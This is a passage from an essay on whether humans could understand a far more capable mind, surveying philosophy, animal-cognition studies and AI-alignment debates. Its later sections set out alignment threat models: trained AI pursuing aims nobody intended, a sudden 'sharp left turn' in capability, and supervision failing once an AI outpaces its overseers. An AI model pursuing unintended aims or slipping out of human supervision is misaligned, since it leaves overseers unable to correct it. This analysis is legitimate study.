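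*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) makes this dependence explicit for neural networks. It defines an "alien concept" as one that plays a causal part in a network's computation but that humans fundamentally cannot understand, and conjectures that there are none. On this view, people with enough time could understand future AIs using memory devices, other cognitive tools and "good, concise explanations". The Chinese room is no objection, because a good explanation has to make sense to the person who receives it. But nobody has shown that every mind has such an explanation.

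Deutsch can also answer the objection by supposing that the person changes. If she had better hardware connected seamlessly to her brain, and came to think with it as she does with her own neurons, she would no longer be like the man with the rule book. The commenter who had imagined himself as a child accepted this and agreed that a future version of himself could come to understand anything, but he doubted that this future self could explain it to him as he is now. This defence turns Deutsch's claim into one about what humans could become, and by Deutsch's own account an ape could become a human too.

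### Adults who cannot read a driving licence

Patel also questioned whether everybody is a universal explainer. By his figures, 21 to 24 per cent of American adults score at the lowest level of a national literacy survey, meaning they cannot find the expiry date on a driving licence or add up a bank deposit slip. He asked whether such a person could come up with the theory of quantum computing.

Deutsch accepted that brain damage leaves some people unable to do such tasks, but said that if the problem affects 24 per cent of the population, it is "definitely not hardware". He compared learning such tasks to learning a language. An acquaintance of his would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to do the work, while some of Deutsch's relatives, forced to migrate, quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak. He thought that people who cannot read a driving licence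 are in effect living in a different culture, and would have to learn a good deal of ours before quantum computing made sense to them. When Patel pressed him on whether they could, he said yes.

Patel then said that the IQ scores of identical twins adopted at birth by different families correlate at about 0.8, as high as when one person takes the test on two different days. Deutsch replied that correlations are everywhere and that researchers cannot control for everything. He suggested that adoptive parents might be unconsciously responding to some feature of appearance that twins share. He admitted that neither the hardware theory nor the software theory offered much of an explanation.

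His account of the twins is strained, since it needs an unidentified trait that affects parents in much the same way in different homes. But the twin evidence weakens his theory less than Patel supposed, because genes might make some people learn more slowly without putting any idea permanently out of their reach. The literacy survey measures what adults can do now, so it doesn't show what they could do after years of good teaching.

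The main problem with Deutsch's theory is that it is hard to test. If he can attribute every failure to learn to motivation or culture, except in cases of brain damage, hardly any failure could count as evidence against the theory.

A LessWrong commenter raised a similar point with DragonGod, asking whether a person with an IQ of 70 is a universal learner, and then about 80 and 90. If there is a sharp threshold, it may fall between one human and another. If the threshold is blurred, some other mind might be further past it than the cleverest human. Aaronson avoids the first problem by specifying a "reasonably intelligent" human. This is a sensible concession, but it means that most people might have to take the word of the few who understood.

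### Thoughts nobody can think

Another common objection is that people could not notice such a limit. One reader of the Deutsch extracts wrote that if there is something a human can't think of, then "a human can't think of it". A commenter on LessWrong asked what a human would observe if such a thing existed.

This is a good answer to anyone who argues that humans have no limits because nobody has ever run into one. But it is not evidence that limits exist, and if they do, people might still be able to detect them. Suppose a larger mind kept predicting the weather correctly and spent centuries trying to teach people how, but every attempt failed. People would then have good evidence that they were missing something, even if they could not say what it was.

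Describing alien minds raises a similar problem. On Aaronson's blog, the mathematician Timothy Gowers remarked that any AI we can imagine is not completely alien, precisely because we can imagine it. He added that this does not rule out a completely alien one.

One LessWrong commenter proposed a thought experiment in which a being called Omega shuts you in a simulated universe. You have eternal youth, unlimited resources and every book ever written, and you can summon other people to help, as long as they are no smarter than you. Omega tells you there is a way out that would be obvious to a superintelligence. Many people will doubt that they would ever find it, though they might still understand it if someone pointed it out. Deutsch claims that universal explainers can create any explanation as well as understand it, so this doubt threatens his claim more than Egan's, which is only about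 understanding.

### Questions and intuitions

Dennett has a reply to cognitive closure that doesn't compare brains with computers. He points out that a monkey cannot even grasp the question about electrons. This counts against McGinn, whose supposed mysteries are all questions that people ask. But someone who can ask a question may still be unable to follow the answer. In Edward's example, the child watching a chess game can ask why the player resigned but will never understand the reply. Dennett's point also doesn't apply to questions that no human has thought of.

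Vlerick and Boudry argue that McGinn confuses two meanings of "understand". People understand something in the representational sense if they have an accurate theory of it. They understand it in the psychological sense if the theory makes intuitive sense to them. Either can occur without the other. For centuries people had a good grasp of Ptolemy's astronomy, in which the Sun goes round the Earth, even though it was wrong.

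According to quantum mechanics, a particle can be in two places at once. Perhaps nobody will ever find this intuitive, but physicists can still use Schrödinger's equation to describe how particles behave. Mathematicians also handle infinity with equations while struggling to imagine infinite space. Vlerick and Boudry say that McGinn shows at most that the link between brain and consciousness will never feel intelligible to us. It doesn't follow that nobody could find the true theory of that link. They also point out that intuitions can change. People once found it absurd that the Earth moves or that invisible organisms can kill.

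This reply seems to succeed against McGinn. It also makes Chomsky's complaint about gravity less worrying, because scientists who give up on intuition may still be gaining knowledge. But it doesn't answer his example of the rat, which has no theory of prime numbers at all, not even one it finds unintuitive. Vlerick and Boudry accept that they have not shown the human mind to be open to everything.

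### Minds that nobody could translate

Donald Davidson questioned whether the idea of a completely alien way of thinking makes sense. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), he treated having a set of concepts as having a language. On this view, a mind with concepts wholly different from ours would have a language that was largely true but that we could not translate. Davidson argued that we cannot understand what "true" means here apart from translation, because to say when a foreign sentence is true, we have to state the conditions in our own words, which amounts to translating it. He also argued that any evidence that we could not interpret a creature's noises would equally be evidence that the creature was not speaking.

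Davidson considered a way around this in which we can translate Saturnian but not Plutonian, and the Saturnians tell us that they can translate Plutonian. He asked how we would know that the Saturnians were really translating. A reader of Egan's interview noticed that Davidson's view fits with Egan's, since on Davidson's account any aliens who think must be translatable.

Nagel answered that the same reasoning would mislead the people he imagined who never pass the mental age of nine. One of them could use it to dismiss general relativity as meaningless because nobody could translate it into their language. We can describe this mistake only because we have the concepts they lack, but the example still makes it hard to believe that what a species can translate limits what is true.

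Even if Davidson is right, he rules out only a mind that we cannot translate at all, which is much less than the planet-sized brain argument needs. A larger mind might talk to us intelligibly about the weather, chess and our health, and still have many other concepts that we could never learn.

### Tools and other people

Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science?*, accept that the unaided brain has limits but deny that these determine what people can understand. Boudry made the same case for general readers in *Human intelligence*, published in The Conversation. Nobody can see X-rays or feel gravitational waves, but people have built instruments that detect both. Mathematics and writing similarly extend reasoning, and groups of people can work out what no member could alone. *The end of science?* adds that there is no fixed limit to the new ways people can combine these aids.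 It argues that believers in cognitive closure should demonstrate, for every alleged mystery, that no possible combination would bring us any closer to a solution.

This is a strong reply to Chomsky and Fodor, who argued from the structure of individual minds. A rat cannot write down its results or ask a colleague to check them. But the reply sets a burden of proof that nobody could meet, because meeting it would mean surveying tools that no one has invented. Nobody can show that some combination of tools will always be enough, either.

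Group work also gives a partial answer to the Chinese room. About a hundred mathematicians proved the classification of the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of the theory of symmetry, in tens of thousands of pages. Each of them understood the part they worked on, rather than copying shapes from a rule book, but perhaps nobody has ever had the whole proof in mind. If people came to understand a planet-sized brain in this way, a research community might have a good account of it while each member understood only a small part.

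## The view that animals are a poor guide to larger minds

No other animal has anything like a research community. This casts doubt on the starting point of the planet-sized brain argument, because a slug's failure to understand people may be weak evidence about how people would fare with a larger mind. Some critics of the comparison deny that slugs, humans and machines can be placed on a single scale of intelligence. Others think a break separates humans from all other animals, so a step above humans need not resemble the step from slug to human.

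### Squirrels and acorns

The best-known attack on the idea of a single scale of intelligence is *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (The Technium, 2017), an essay by Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of Wired magazine. Kelly asks readers to imagine ranking eight animals by intelligence, including a squirrel, a parrot, a blue whale and an octopus. He says nobody has evidence for any such ranking. A squirrel, he says, can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but it is dim in other ways. He thinks every mind combines many kinds of thinking in its own proportions, and concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.

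The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel give a more careful version in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in an environment. Suppose someone lists every type of task, measures how well a system does at each, and combines the results into a score:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

Here a₁ is the system's ability at the first task and w₁ is the importance of that task. The abilities may be plain facts about the system, but someone has to choose the list of tasks and their weights. Equally reasonable choices might give the same system very different scores. Chilson and Schwitzgebel allow for more complicated formulas, but the same problem arises. They expect AI to remain a "strange intelligence", far better than people at some tasks, worse at others, and prone to mistakes that few people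 would make.

### Superpowers

*More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* (Aaronson, 2022) includes Pinker's answer to a question from the blogger Sarah Constantin. Pinker accepts that people differ in *g*, a single factor that accounts for much of the variation in intelligence test scores. Constantin asked why *g* would not still make sense well beyond the human range.

Pinker replied that *g* describes differences among humans and has nothing to do with AI. He compared it to the overall score in a pentathlon. Better swimmers may also tend to be better fencers, but the overall score does not explain how bodies work, and imagining a "superathlete" does not help develop new technology. He added that if superintelligence meant a very high IQ score, it would have arrived in the 1970s, when simple programs could already beat people at recalling strings of digits. He thought "superintelligence"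 was like "superpower". Anyone can imagine Superman, and people build machines that fly or see X-rays, but each machine uses its own technology rather than a general "superpower".

In reply, Aaronson imagined a nineteenth-century sceptic being told of a device that could be used to talk to friends, play music, read books and do difficult calculations. The sceptic could reasonably have doubted that one machine would do such different things, but would have been wrong. Pinker had also argued that AI's successes came from engineering aimed at particular problems. That described the field better in 2022 than it does now, when a single language model can translate, write programs and answer questions about law.

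Aaronson also suggested that "superintelligence" could mean a mind that exceeds the mathematician John von Neumann in understanding and insight by as much as von Neumann exceeded an average person. This comparison doesn't involve animals, and it makes the gap look less hopeless, because many mathematicians less gifted than von Neumann learned his results and taught them to their students.

### Winning every event

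Pinker's pentathlon analogy can also be used against him. When two athletes each win some of the events, the overall result depends on the scoring rules, but an athlete who wins all five comes out ahead under any sensible rules. Likewise, a mind that is better at every task on the list gets a higher total score, whatever positive weights the tasks are given. Superintelligence comes close to this case, since it is usually defined as outperforming humans at nearly every task.

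The critics weaken the second step of the planet-sized brain argument, because without a scale nobody can say when two gaps are equal. A defender can fall back on the claim that some possible mind is better than ours at everything that bears on understanding. That seems plausible, but the comparison with the slug no longer supports it.

*There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a blog post replying to Kelly, counts only the skills that help an agent predict and influence the world, so it doesn't need a single scale of intelligence. There may be no answer to whether a squirrel or a person is smarter overall, but people decide whether to cut down the wood the squirrel lives in. Similarly, a system could be better than humans at planning, persuasion and engineering and still be very bad at folding laundry. Aaronson similarly asked Pinker whether people should feel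 safe with a machine that did everything important better than they could, just because it was a tool.

Kelly argues that minds involve trade-offs, so a mind that does everything, like a Swiss army knife, will do nothing as well as a specialist. He also asks why human intelligence could not already be at or near the maximum. The blog post accepts that no mind can be the best at everything, but points out that a dangerous one would only have to be better than people at the things that matter. It adds that people who are good at one kind of mental task tend to be good at others, whereas Kelly's view suggests that these abilities should compete. A machine could also give up much of what human brains have to do, such as keeping a body alive and staying on good terms with the group, in exchange for better reasoning.

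Kelly offers no evidence that humans are near the maximum. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk by the programmer Maciej Ceglowski, contains a good reason to doubt that they are, although Ceglowski is a critic of superintelligence. Someone who met a cheetah before the industrial age might have thought that nothing could go faster. Motorcycles do, but they could exist only after evolution had produced people to build them.

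### Cats, emus and salamanders

Ceglowski's own objection is that people treat intelligence like processor speed and assume that a smarter mind could imitate any less intelligent one, which he doubts. He argues that Stephen Hawking could have studied his cat's behaviour for years and still failed to persuade it to get into a carrier. He also cites the Australian army's use of machine guns against emus in the 1930s, when the birds scattered and mostly got away.

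These examples show that intelligence doesn't guarantee control in every encounter. They look less reassuring over a longer period, since people decide where most pet cats live and whether they breed, and Australian bounty hunters later killed tens of thousands of emus. The cat is more useful as an example of misunderstanding. Ceglowski remarks that an entity far above us might be no more able to think like a human than we are to think like a cat. If so, a planet-sized brain could misunderstand people as badly as they misunderstand it. This doesn't count against the planet-sized brain argument, but it would matter to anyone who has to deal with such a brain.

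The technology writer Venkatesh Rao went further in *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism* (2022), calling the usual talk of superintelligence "philosophical nonsense". He uses "hyperanthropomorphism" for the habit of taking a trait that people see in themselves, such as general intelligence or intention, and attributing a "super" version of it to machines. He thinks people do this by picking something they can count, such as how many moves ahead a program looks, and treating more of it as more intelligence. By that standard, he says, a printed bus timetable thinks 1,000 moves ahead and is smarter than anyone who cannot memorise it.

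The timetable example is a good reason not to rely on one number. But a timetable lists the same buses even when roadworks close the route, whereas a chess engine responds to an unexpected move by working out a new plan. This ability to adapt is much of what people mean when they call a system intelligent.

Rao also thinks words like "intelligence" make sense only for something that has experiences, or, as Nagel put it, when there is "something it is like" to be that thing. He doubts that this is true of a model trained on text from the internet, though he allows that it might be true of a robot with a body. This condition seems too strict, because Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess and hardly anyone thinks it had to experience the game to win.

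Rao thinks that with good enough technology, a person might experience roughly what it is like to be a salamander, but a salamander could never experience being a person, because its brain is simpler. By the same rule, no person could experience being a mind with a more complex brain than ours. So if "understanding" another mind means imagining what it is like to be that mind, Rao accepts most of the planet-sized brain argument, even though he opposes it.

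Giving up the single scale doesn't make other minds easier to understand. Kelly's essay lists possible minds, including one that uses quantum computing and has a logic people cannot follow. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say people struggle even to grasp what an octopus wants, and they expect AI to be stranger. Their example is image classifiers, programs that label pictures, which can mislabel a picture after a change too slight for a person to notice. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that classifiers in such cases were responding consistently to real patterns in the pictures that people cannot see. The classifiers were hard to understand because they worked differently from people, even though they were not superior in general.

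### What a sea slug can learn

The other criticism of the comparison depends on what animals can and cannot do. The sea slug is a good place to start, because biologists know an unusual amount about how one species, *Aplysia*, learns. The slug breathes through a gill and pulls it in when something touches it. Kandel (2012), in *The molecular biology of memory*, lists five kinds of learning that change this reflex:

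- **Habituation:** the slug responds less and less to a harmless touch that keeps happening.
- **Dishabituation:** a new, stronger stimulus brings the faded response back.
- **Sensitization:** after a shock to the tail, the slug responds more strongly to other touches.
- **Classical conditioning:** the slug learns that a touch in one place comes just before a shock.
- **Operant conditioning:** the slug learns from the consequences of what it does.

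The effects can be large. *Transcriptional Changes Fade Prior to Long-Term Memory for Sensitization* describes how researchers trained 32 slugs on one side of the body and timed how long they kept their siphons (breathing spouts) pulled in after a stimulus. A day later, the average had risen from 11 seconds to 20 on the trained side and had not changed on the other. By the fifth day, the slugs had partly forgotten the training.

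Eric Kandel, who shared a Nobel Prize for this research, and his colleagues traced sensitization to particular molecules. A shock to the tail releases serotonin onto the neurons that sense touch. This raises the level of a messenger molecule, cAMP, which activates an enzyme called PKA. The sensing neuron then releases more transmitter onto the neuron that moves the gill, so the same touch has a bigger effect. The researchers tested this chain by injecting first cAMP and later the active part of PKA into the sensing neurons. Each injection strengthened the connection without a shock.

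One shock produces a memory that lasts minutes. After repeated shocks at intervals, PKA moves into the neuron's nucleus and activates CREB-1, a protein that switches on genes. The neuron then grows new connections, and the memory can last for weeks. When researchers blocked CREB-1, the neurons kept the short-term change but lost the long-term one. When they removed a related protein that acts as a brake, a single dose of serotonin strengthened the connection for days. According to *ERK1/2*, a review of research on one of the enzymes involved, shocks 45 minutes apart produced long-term memory in *Aplysia*, but shocks 15 or 60 minutes apart did not.

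Kukushkin told Into the Impossible that slugs are a better starting point than mice for understanding the mind. He sees the beginnings of abstract thought in this reflex. The neuron that pulls in the siphon receives signals from both the tail and the head. If the tail has had more shocks, its connection becomes the stronger of the two. The neuron then responds to touch in general, but more strongly to the more dangerous kind, and Kukushkin counts this as a minimal abstract idea. He thinks people build their ideas in a similar way, finding the pattern of a day in light and dark, then the pattern of a year in the days, and eventually a pattern they call themselves. He describes consciousness as "a matter of scale", with no sudden break.

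The molecular evidence favours continuity. Flies with faulty memories often have defects in the same cAMP pathway, and mammals also use CREB. But the continuity extends too far to support Kukushkin's conclusion. His own laboratory found that human kidney cells, like neurons, respond differently to spaced chemical pulses than to one long pulse, and use the same molecules to do so. *Engineering Basal Cognition* cautions that this result came from specially engineered cells under controlled conditions. If kidney cells store information with the same molecules as a physicist's neurons, those molecules cannot explain what the physicist knows. Any break between animals and humans must come from how neurons are arranged or what they learn.

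### Apes and toddlers

Apes are a better test because they are our closest living relatives. In a 2007 study in Science, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same set of tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. Some tests concerned the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward or choosing the larger of two amounts. Others were social, such as following someone's gaze or copying a solution that an adult just showed them.

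| Group | Number tested | Physical tests correct | Social tests correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children aged 2½ | 105 | 68% | 74% |
| Chimpanzees | 106 | 68% | 36% |
| Orangutans | 32 | 59% | 33% |

The toddlers did no better than the chimpanzees on tests involving objects and amounts, but scored about twice as high on the social tests. The difference was greatest in learning by watching, where most of the children succeeded and hardly any of the apes did. Herrmann and her colleagues concluded that humans have evolved special skills for learning from other people, and that children later use these skills to acquire most of their other advantages.

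The primatologist Frans de Waal and others objected that the social tests were unfair because the children were dealing with an adult of their own species, with a parent nearby, while the apes were dealing with a human. This could explain part of the social gap, but it does not affect the more surprising result that human toddlers had no general lead over chimpanzees. If a break depended only on having a better brain for every kind of task, one would expect some sign of it by age two and a half.

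### Relations between relations

Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli made the most detailed case for a break between human and animal minds in a 2008 paper. *Darwin's mistake* takes its title from Darwin's claim that the mental difference between humans and the higher animals was one of degree and not of kind. Penn and his colleagues argued that many animals can perceive relations, such as one thing being bigger than another, but that only humans can reason about relations between relations.

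In a standard test, an animal sees a pair of identical shapes, AA, and has to choose between BB and CD. The right answer is BB, although it has no shape in common with AA. To get it right, the animal has to notice that the shapes in BB are related to each other in the same way as the shapes in AA, and most animals find this very hard.

Penn and his colleagues pointed to evidence that pigeons and baboons were judging only how varied a display looked when they seemed to understand "same" and "different" in experiments with displays of 16 icons. Sixteen identical icons have 0 bits of variety, sixteen different ones have 4, and two different ones have 1. An animal that had learned to tell 0 from 4 would find two different icons closer to "same", and the animals did tend to make this mistake.

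Critics replied with counterexamples. Irene Pepperberg's parrot Alex could say whether two objects had the same colour, shape or material, and he answered "none" if they had nothing in common. In a 2015 study, experimenters taught two hooded crows to match identical items, and the crows then passed the test with pairs without further training. A few baboons have also learned to pass it after thousands of attempts. Penn and his colleagues could answer that the successful animals used some simpler cue, perhaps the symmetry of two identical shapes side by side. They may be right, but if they can always find a simpler cue, no experiment on animals will count against their theory.

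Children's results are more of a problem for this view. Stella Christie and Dedre Gentner reported in 2014 that children under four also failed the test with pairs, but did better after certain kinds of experience with words. Chimpanzees can pass it too if they have first learned to use one plastic token for "same" and another for "different". Young children have human brains, so their failure suggests that people are not born able to reason in this way. At least part of the ability seems to come from having symbols for relations, which children learn from other people.

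The apparent gap between humans and chimpanzees may also be partly due to the extinction of humans' nearest relatives, including Neanderthals and *Homo erectus*. If they were still alive, the difference might look more gradual.

### What people learn from one another

An experiment by Lewis Dean and colleagues in 2012 shows how much learning from others can help. They gave groups of children, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys a puzzle box with three stages, each of which built on the one before and gave a better reward. One of 33 chimpanzees reached the last stage within 30 hours, and no capuchin did in 53 hours. The children, aged three or four, had only two and a half hours, but in five of the eight groups at least two children reached the last stage. They showed each other what to do, copied each other and sometimes gave away their rewards, and the children who received more such help did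 better.

Adults can do very badly without the right cultural knowledge. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich tells the story of Robert Burke and William Wills, who ran out of food while exploring inland Australia in 1861. They ate a fern called nardoo, which the local Yandruwandha people knew how to prepare safely. Burke and Wills didn't know all the steps and died, apparently of malnutrition. They had the same kind of brains as the Yandruwandha, but they couldn't work out in a few weeks what the Yandruwandha had learned over many generations.

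Language makes it much easier to pass on this kind of knowledge. Kukushkin says every other communication system in nature, as far as anyone knows, has a limited number of messages, while people can make endlessly many sentences from a small stock of words. Apes have learned signs from human teachers, and one ape taught some of hers to another, but the second ape learned far fewer and the signs spread no further. When Nicaragua opened its first school for deaf children, a few hundred pupils who had grown up without any language began inventing one within months, and people there still use it.

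This evidence suggests that humans differ from other animals partly because they are born ready to learn from each other, and partly because of what they have learned. Once a species can accumulate what its members learn, a modest difference between brains could lead to a very large difference in knowledge. What a species can achieve may therefore jump even if its brain evolved gradually.

### A ceiling on natural intelligence

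James Miles argues in *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets* (2024), a Philosophy Now article, that a break of this kind would also set a limit. He builds on *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), in which John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry counted eight major changes in how living things store and pass on information, the last of which is human language.

Miles thinks natural intelligence has two limits. The first is that cleverer animals are better at cheating each other, so their groups have to stay small. Wildebeest gather in their tens of thousands, but chimpanzees rarely live in groups of more than a hundred, and groups that small cannot support writing or scholarship. Humans got past this limit when shared ideas let them hold large groups together. The second limit, Miles argues, is that culture shaped their behaviour from then on and natural selection had nothing left to act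 on, so they stopped getting smarter. He thinks the same would happen on any other planet. He concludes that aliens may have better technology than ours but will have an average IQ of around 100, and that people are as smart as the universe can get.

The argument has several weaknesses. Culture doesn't stop natural selection. After some peoples took up dairy farming, for example, the ability to digest milk in adulthood spread among them because it helped their children survive. If cleverer people in a large society had more surviving children, genes that made them clever would spread too. Miles also gives no reason why selection should stop at the same level in every species. Another species might be much cleverer when it started to talk than our ancestors were when they did. The average human IQ of 100 isn't evidence of a common stopping point, because psychologists scale the tests to make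 the average 100.

Even if Miles were right on all these points, his ceiling would apply only to minds that evolve naturally, because engineers don't have to wait for selection to favour intelligence. Miles does worry about advanced AI, but mainly because he thinks it could turn out as ruthless as most products of evolution.

### What a break would show

Suppose there is a break, and that the slug fails to understand people because it lacks something all humans have, such as language or the ability to reason about relations. The slug would then fail whether or not any possible mind was beyond human understanding:

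P(slug fails | such a mind is possible) ≈ P(slug fails | no such mind is possible) ≈ 1

If a slug would fail to understand humans whether or not humans could understand a far more capable mind, its failure is not evidence for either possibility. The slug would be better evidence if understanding faded smoothly as the gap between two minds grew, because its failure would then be one instance of a general rule. Nobody has settled whether understanding fades this way. The tests on apes and children suggest that humans differ from other animals at least partly because of symbols and teaching, so the slug comparison is only weak evidence of a further gap between humans and a far more capable mind.

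The same evidence gives some reason to hope that people could understand a larger mind. If that mind wanted to be understood, it could use words and examples, and could invent new terms, as teachers do with children. No one has been able to explain things to a slug or an ape in this way.

None of this rules out another break above humans. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* describes human language as a deeply vague way to coordinate knowledge and plans. If the parts of a larger mind could share everything they had learned directly, without using words, that might change what the mind could think as much as language changed what people could think. Language is the latest entry on Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's list, which covers about four billion years, but that is no evidence that no others will follow.

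## Whether natural selection shows that makers cannot grasp what they make

The companion to the slug comparison starts from how human minds came to exist. In steps:

1. Natural selection tends to raise inclusive genetic fitness, which is an organism's success in passing on its genes, counting the copies that its relatives carry.
2. It produced human minds without any grasp of how they work.
3. Those minds pursue other things. People use contraception, for example, to have sex without having children.
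4. Developers make AI systems by a process that resembles natural selection.
5. Developers may therefore produce minds that pursue aims nobody intended and that nobody can understand.

The fifth step combines two conclusions, and writers who use the analogy mostly care about the one about aims. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares pointed out that apes ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good. When their descendants became able to reason about fitness, they didn't start eating for the sake of fitness, and they invented condoms. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023), he added that humans could have ended up liking whatever food they thought would help their genes, but instead have a messy set of specific tastes, such as liking ice cream frozen but not melted.

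Makers can shape a mind's aims without understanding it, and can understand a mind without being able to shape its aims. Dog breeders produced loyal dogs long before anyone knew about neurons. A couple may know exactly why their daughter wants to leave the family farm and still be unable to change her mind. Contraception is therefore evidence only about whether makers can control aims. The claim that makers cannot understand what they make has to rest on the fact that natural selection has no understanding of the human mind.

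### A process without a mind

Yudkowsky drew a map of possible minds. All humans fit into a tiny dot on it because their brains are so alike. Around the dot is a region of minds that may be far cleverer than ours but would still be people in some sense. A larger region holds whatever those minds might grow into, and the rest of the map holds every other possible mind, including very strange AIs. Yudkowsky put natural selection outside the map, in a wider space of optimisation processes, which steer towards some outcomes rather than others, whether or not they involve thinking. At first, selection consisted of things in a tidal pool copying themselves, mutating and sometimes dying.

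If he is right, the fact that natural selection doesn't understand what it produces is weak evidence about makers who can think. Selection has no understanding of bacteria either, so the sophistication of human minds can't be the reason. Its products also aren't always hard to understand. ATP synthase, a molecular machine that animals, plants and bacteria share, has hardly changed in two billion years. It contains a freely rotating wheel, and biochemists have worked out how the wheel turns.

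In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that natural selection works only by trial and error, whereas people can also judge an idea by considering whether it is plausible, consistent and in line with what they already know. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, mostly by this second method. Without it, selection is limited to tasks that allow an extraordinary amount of trial and error.

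One reader asked Yudkowsky what he meant by a mind, if a human brain is one and evolution is not. He had not defined the term, so the line he draws between minds and other things looks rather arbitrary. But the objection to the analogy doesn't depend on where he draws that line, because understanding something requires at least some representation of it. A genome contains instructions that help to build a brain, but, like a recipe, it doesn't understand what its instructions produce.

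Yudkowsky also warned against rules about all minds, because every possible mind is a chance for the rule to fail, and there are about 2 to the power of a trillion minds that could be specified in a trillion bits. His warning applies both to the rule that no maker can understand a mind cleverer than itself and to Deutsch's claim that people can understand any mind. The same count favours the claim that at least one possible mind is beyond us. However, a rule that follows from what it is to be a mind holds for every mind, no matter how many there are. People will also only ever have to deal with the few minds that somebody builds.

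### Training as a kind of selection

A defender of the analogy can reply that developers also leave most of their work to a mindless process. To train a neural network, they choose its layout and collect examples. A program then measures how far the network's output is from the right answer. For each of the network's adjustable numbers, the program calculates which way to move the number to reduce the error, shifts them all slightly, and repeats. This procedure, called gradient descent, doesn't require anyone to know what the numbers have come to represent.

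Zack Davis's dialogue *The Standard Analogy* (2024) discusses this reply through a pessimist, Doomimir, and an optimist, Simplicia. "You didn't build that," Doomimir says of recent AI. He argues that gradient descent did the detailed engineering and that its products are opaque in a way that no bridge or engine is. Simplicia answers that researchers do understand their methods. For example, the signal that guides training used to vary too sharply to be useful in very deep networks. Researchers found that connections that skip some layers make the signal smoother, and they can explain why.

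Doomimir replies that this is knowledge of how to train a network, and asks what program the training has built. Simplicia answers uncomfortably that people are working on it, though she later mentions a small network in which researchers identified a method for doing arithmetic. Doomimir has the stronger argument here because, as with the newer chess engines, knowing the training method doesn't explain the network's answers.

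Soares similarly complains that AI researchers once hoped to find a theory of how minds work, but failed. The people who now build the strongest systems have mostly stopped trying, he writes, because the fastest route to more powerful AI teaches them little about how it works. But he also says that if researchers succeeded, they could write small programs by hand that do part of what a trained system does, and could predict its odd failures before seeing them. So Soares thinks this understanding is possible but missing. He worries that it will come too late, partly because whatever helps people understand an AI is also likely to help them make it more capable.

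A reader of Soares's essay found it strange to say that AI became less scientific once there were working systems to study. He cited the Wright brothers, who found that much of the published aerodynamics was wrong and collected their own data while working on gliders. This is a fair point about method, because training can give researchers something to examine before they have a theory of it.

It also matters who takes the place of natural selection in the analogy. If gradient descent does, the conclusion is true but harmless, since nobody expected a training procedure to understand anything. If the developers do, they have advantages that selection never had. Selective breeding lies somewhere in between:

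| | Natural selection | Selective breeding | Training a network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Which genes are common | Which animals have offspring | The network's adjustable numbers |
| Feedback | Whether an organism passes on its genes | The traits a breeder checks | Errors on up to billions of examples |
| Who can study the results as they appear | Nobody, for most of its history | The breeder | The developers |

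Breeders do get surprises. Davis mentions that selecting the hens that lay the most eggs in a coop can produce aggressive birds that make their neighbours lay less. When experimenters selected insects for small populations, they got insects that ate larvae rather than insects that bred more slowly. Both results are fairly simple to explain once someone has seen them; a hen, for example, can lay more eggs than her neighbours by bullying them.

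Developers can study a network far more closely than a breeder can study a hen's brain. They can copy it, run it on any input, change a single number and run it again. So the fact that natural selection had no understanding of what it produced doesn't mean developers must lack it too. They may still fail, because a network has billions of numbers and developers can look at them without understanding what they do.

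Writers still compare the development of AI with evolution. Robert Wright's book *The God Test* presents AI as the outcome of a kind of evolution, and a 2026 review objects that this makes AI sound more mysterious and frightening than it is. The reviewer has a point about the history of AI, because people chose the methods and the data. But people can know that history and still not understand what training puts inside a network.

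### A designer who goes away

Byrnes agrees that natural selection is a poor model of an AI developer, so he replaces it with an intelligent designer called Ev, a demigod working 100,000 years ago who wants humans to have high genetic fitness. She gives them a brain that learns during life and inborn drives such as an aversion to pain and a liking for sweet food. She tests a few groups in Africa, makes adjustments and leaves. In Byrnes's analogy, Ev's design corresponds to the code that programmers write, and a human lifetime corresponds to the training of an AI.

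In Byrnes's thought experiment, Ev returns in 2025 to check on the humans she designed and finds ice cream, video games and astrology. People take drugs to change the hunger she gave them, and few men offer their life savings to become sperm donors. Ev had earlier designed wasps and trees, and checked on each after 5,000 generations. They sometimes surprised her too, usually because the climate had changed or another species had arrived. Humans surprised her much more, because they kept inventing things that changed their own circumstances.

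This is a better argument than the original. Ev knows how humans learn and what they find rewarding, so her surprise can't be explained by her having no mind. She didn't foresee ice cream, but when she sees it, she can work out why people like it, because she put the sweetness detectors on their tongues. The story supports the view that makers cannot *predict* everything their products will do, but gives little reason to think that they could not *explain* it afterwards.

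Even the failure of prediction may be partly Ev's fault. Simplicia thinks aliens who had watched early humans could have foreseen that civilised ones would care about sex, sugar and fun rather than the frequency of their genes. Doomimir accepts that sane aliens could have, but doubts that people are as good at predicting their own AIs. Byrnes raises a similar objection to his own story and answers that hindsight makes the prediction look easy, and that an advanced AI would have options nobody had thought of.

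Byrnes also considers three tools that real developers have and Ev did not use: testing a system before releasing it, looking inside it and supervising it as it works. He favours testing but doesn't think it can give much confidence. He has seen a great deal of human behaviour and can introspect on his own mind, yet he is "radically uncertain" about what people will be like in the distant future. He takes supervision more seriously, since Ev was away for 100,000 years. But continued supervision depends on people being able to follow an AI that keeps making discoveries, and he is mostly pessimistic about that.

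### The dispute over sudden jumps

Much of the argument about evolution concerns what Soares calls the "sharp left turn". He expects that AI systems will at some point start to perform very well in areas far from their training, as humans did when they began to reshape the world, and that whatever had kept their aims aligned will then fail. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), the AI researcher Quintin Pope argued that the human jump in ability had a cause that AI development lacks.

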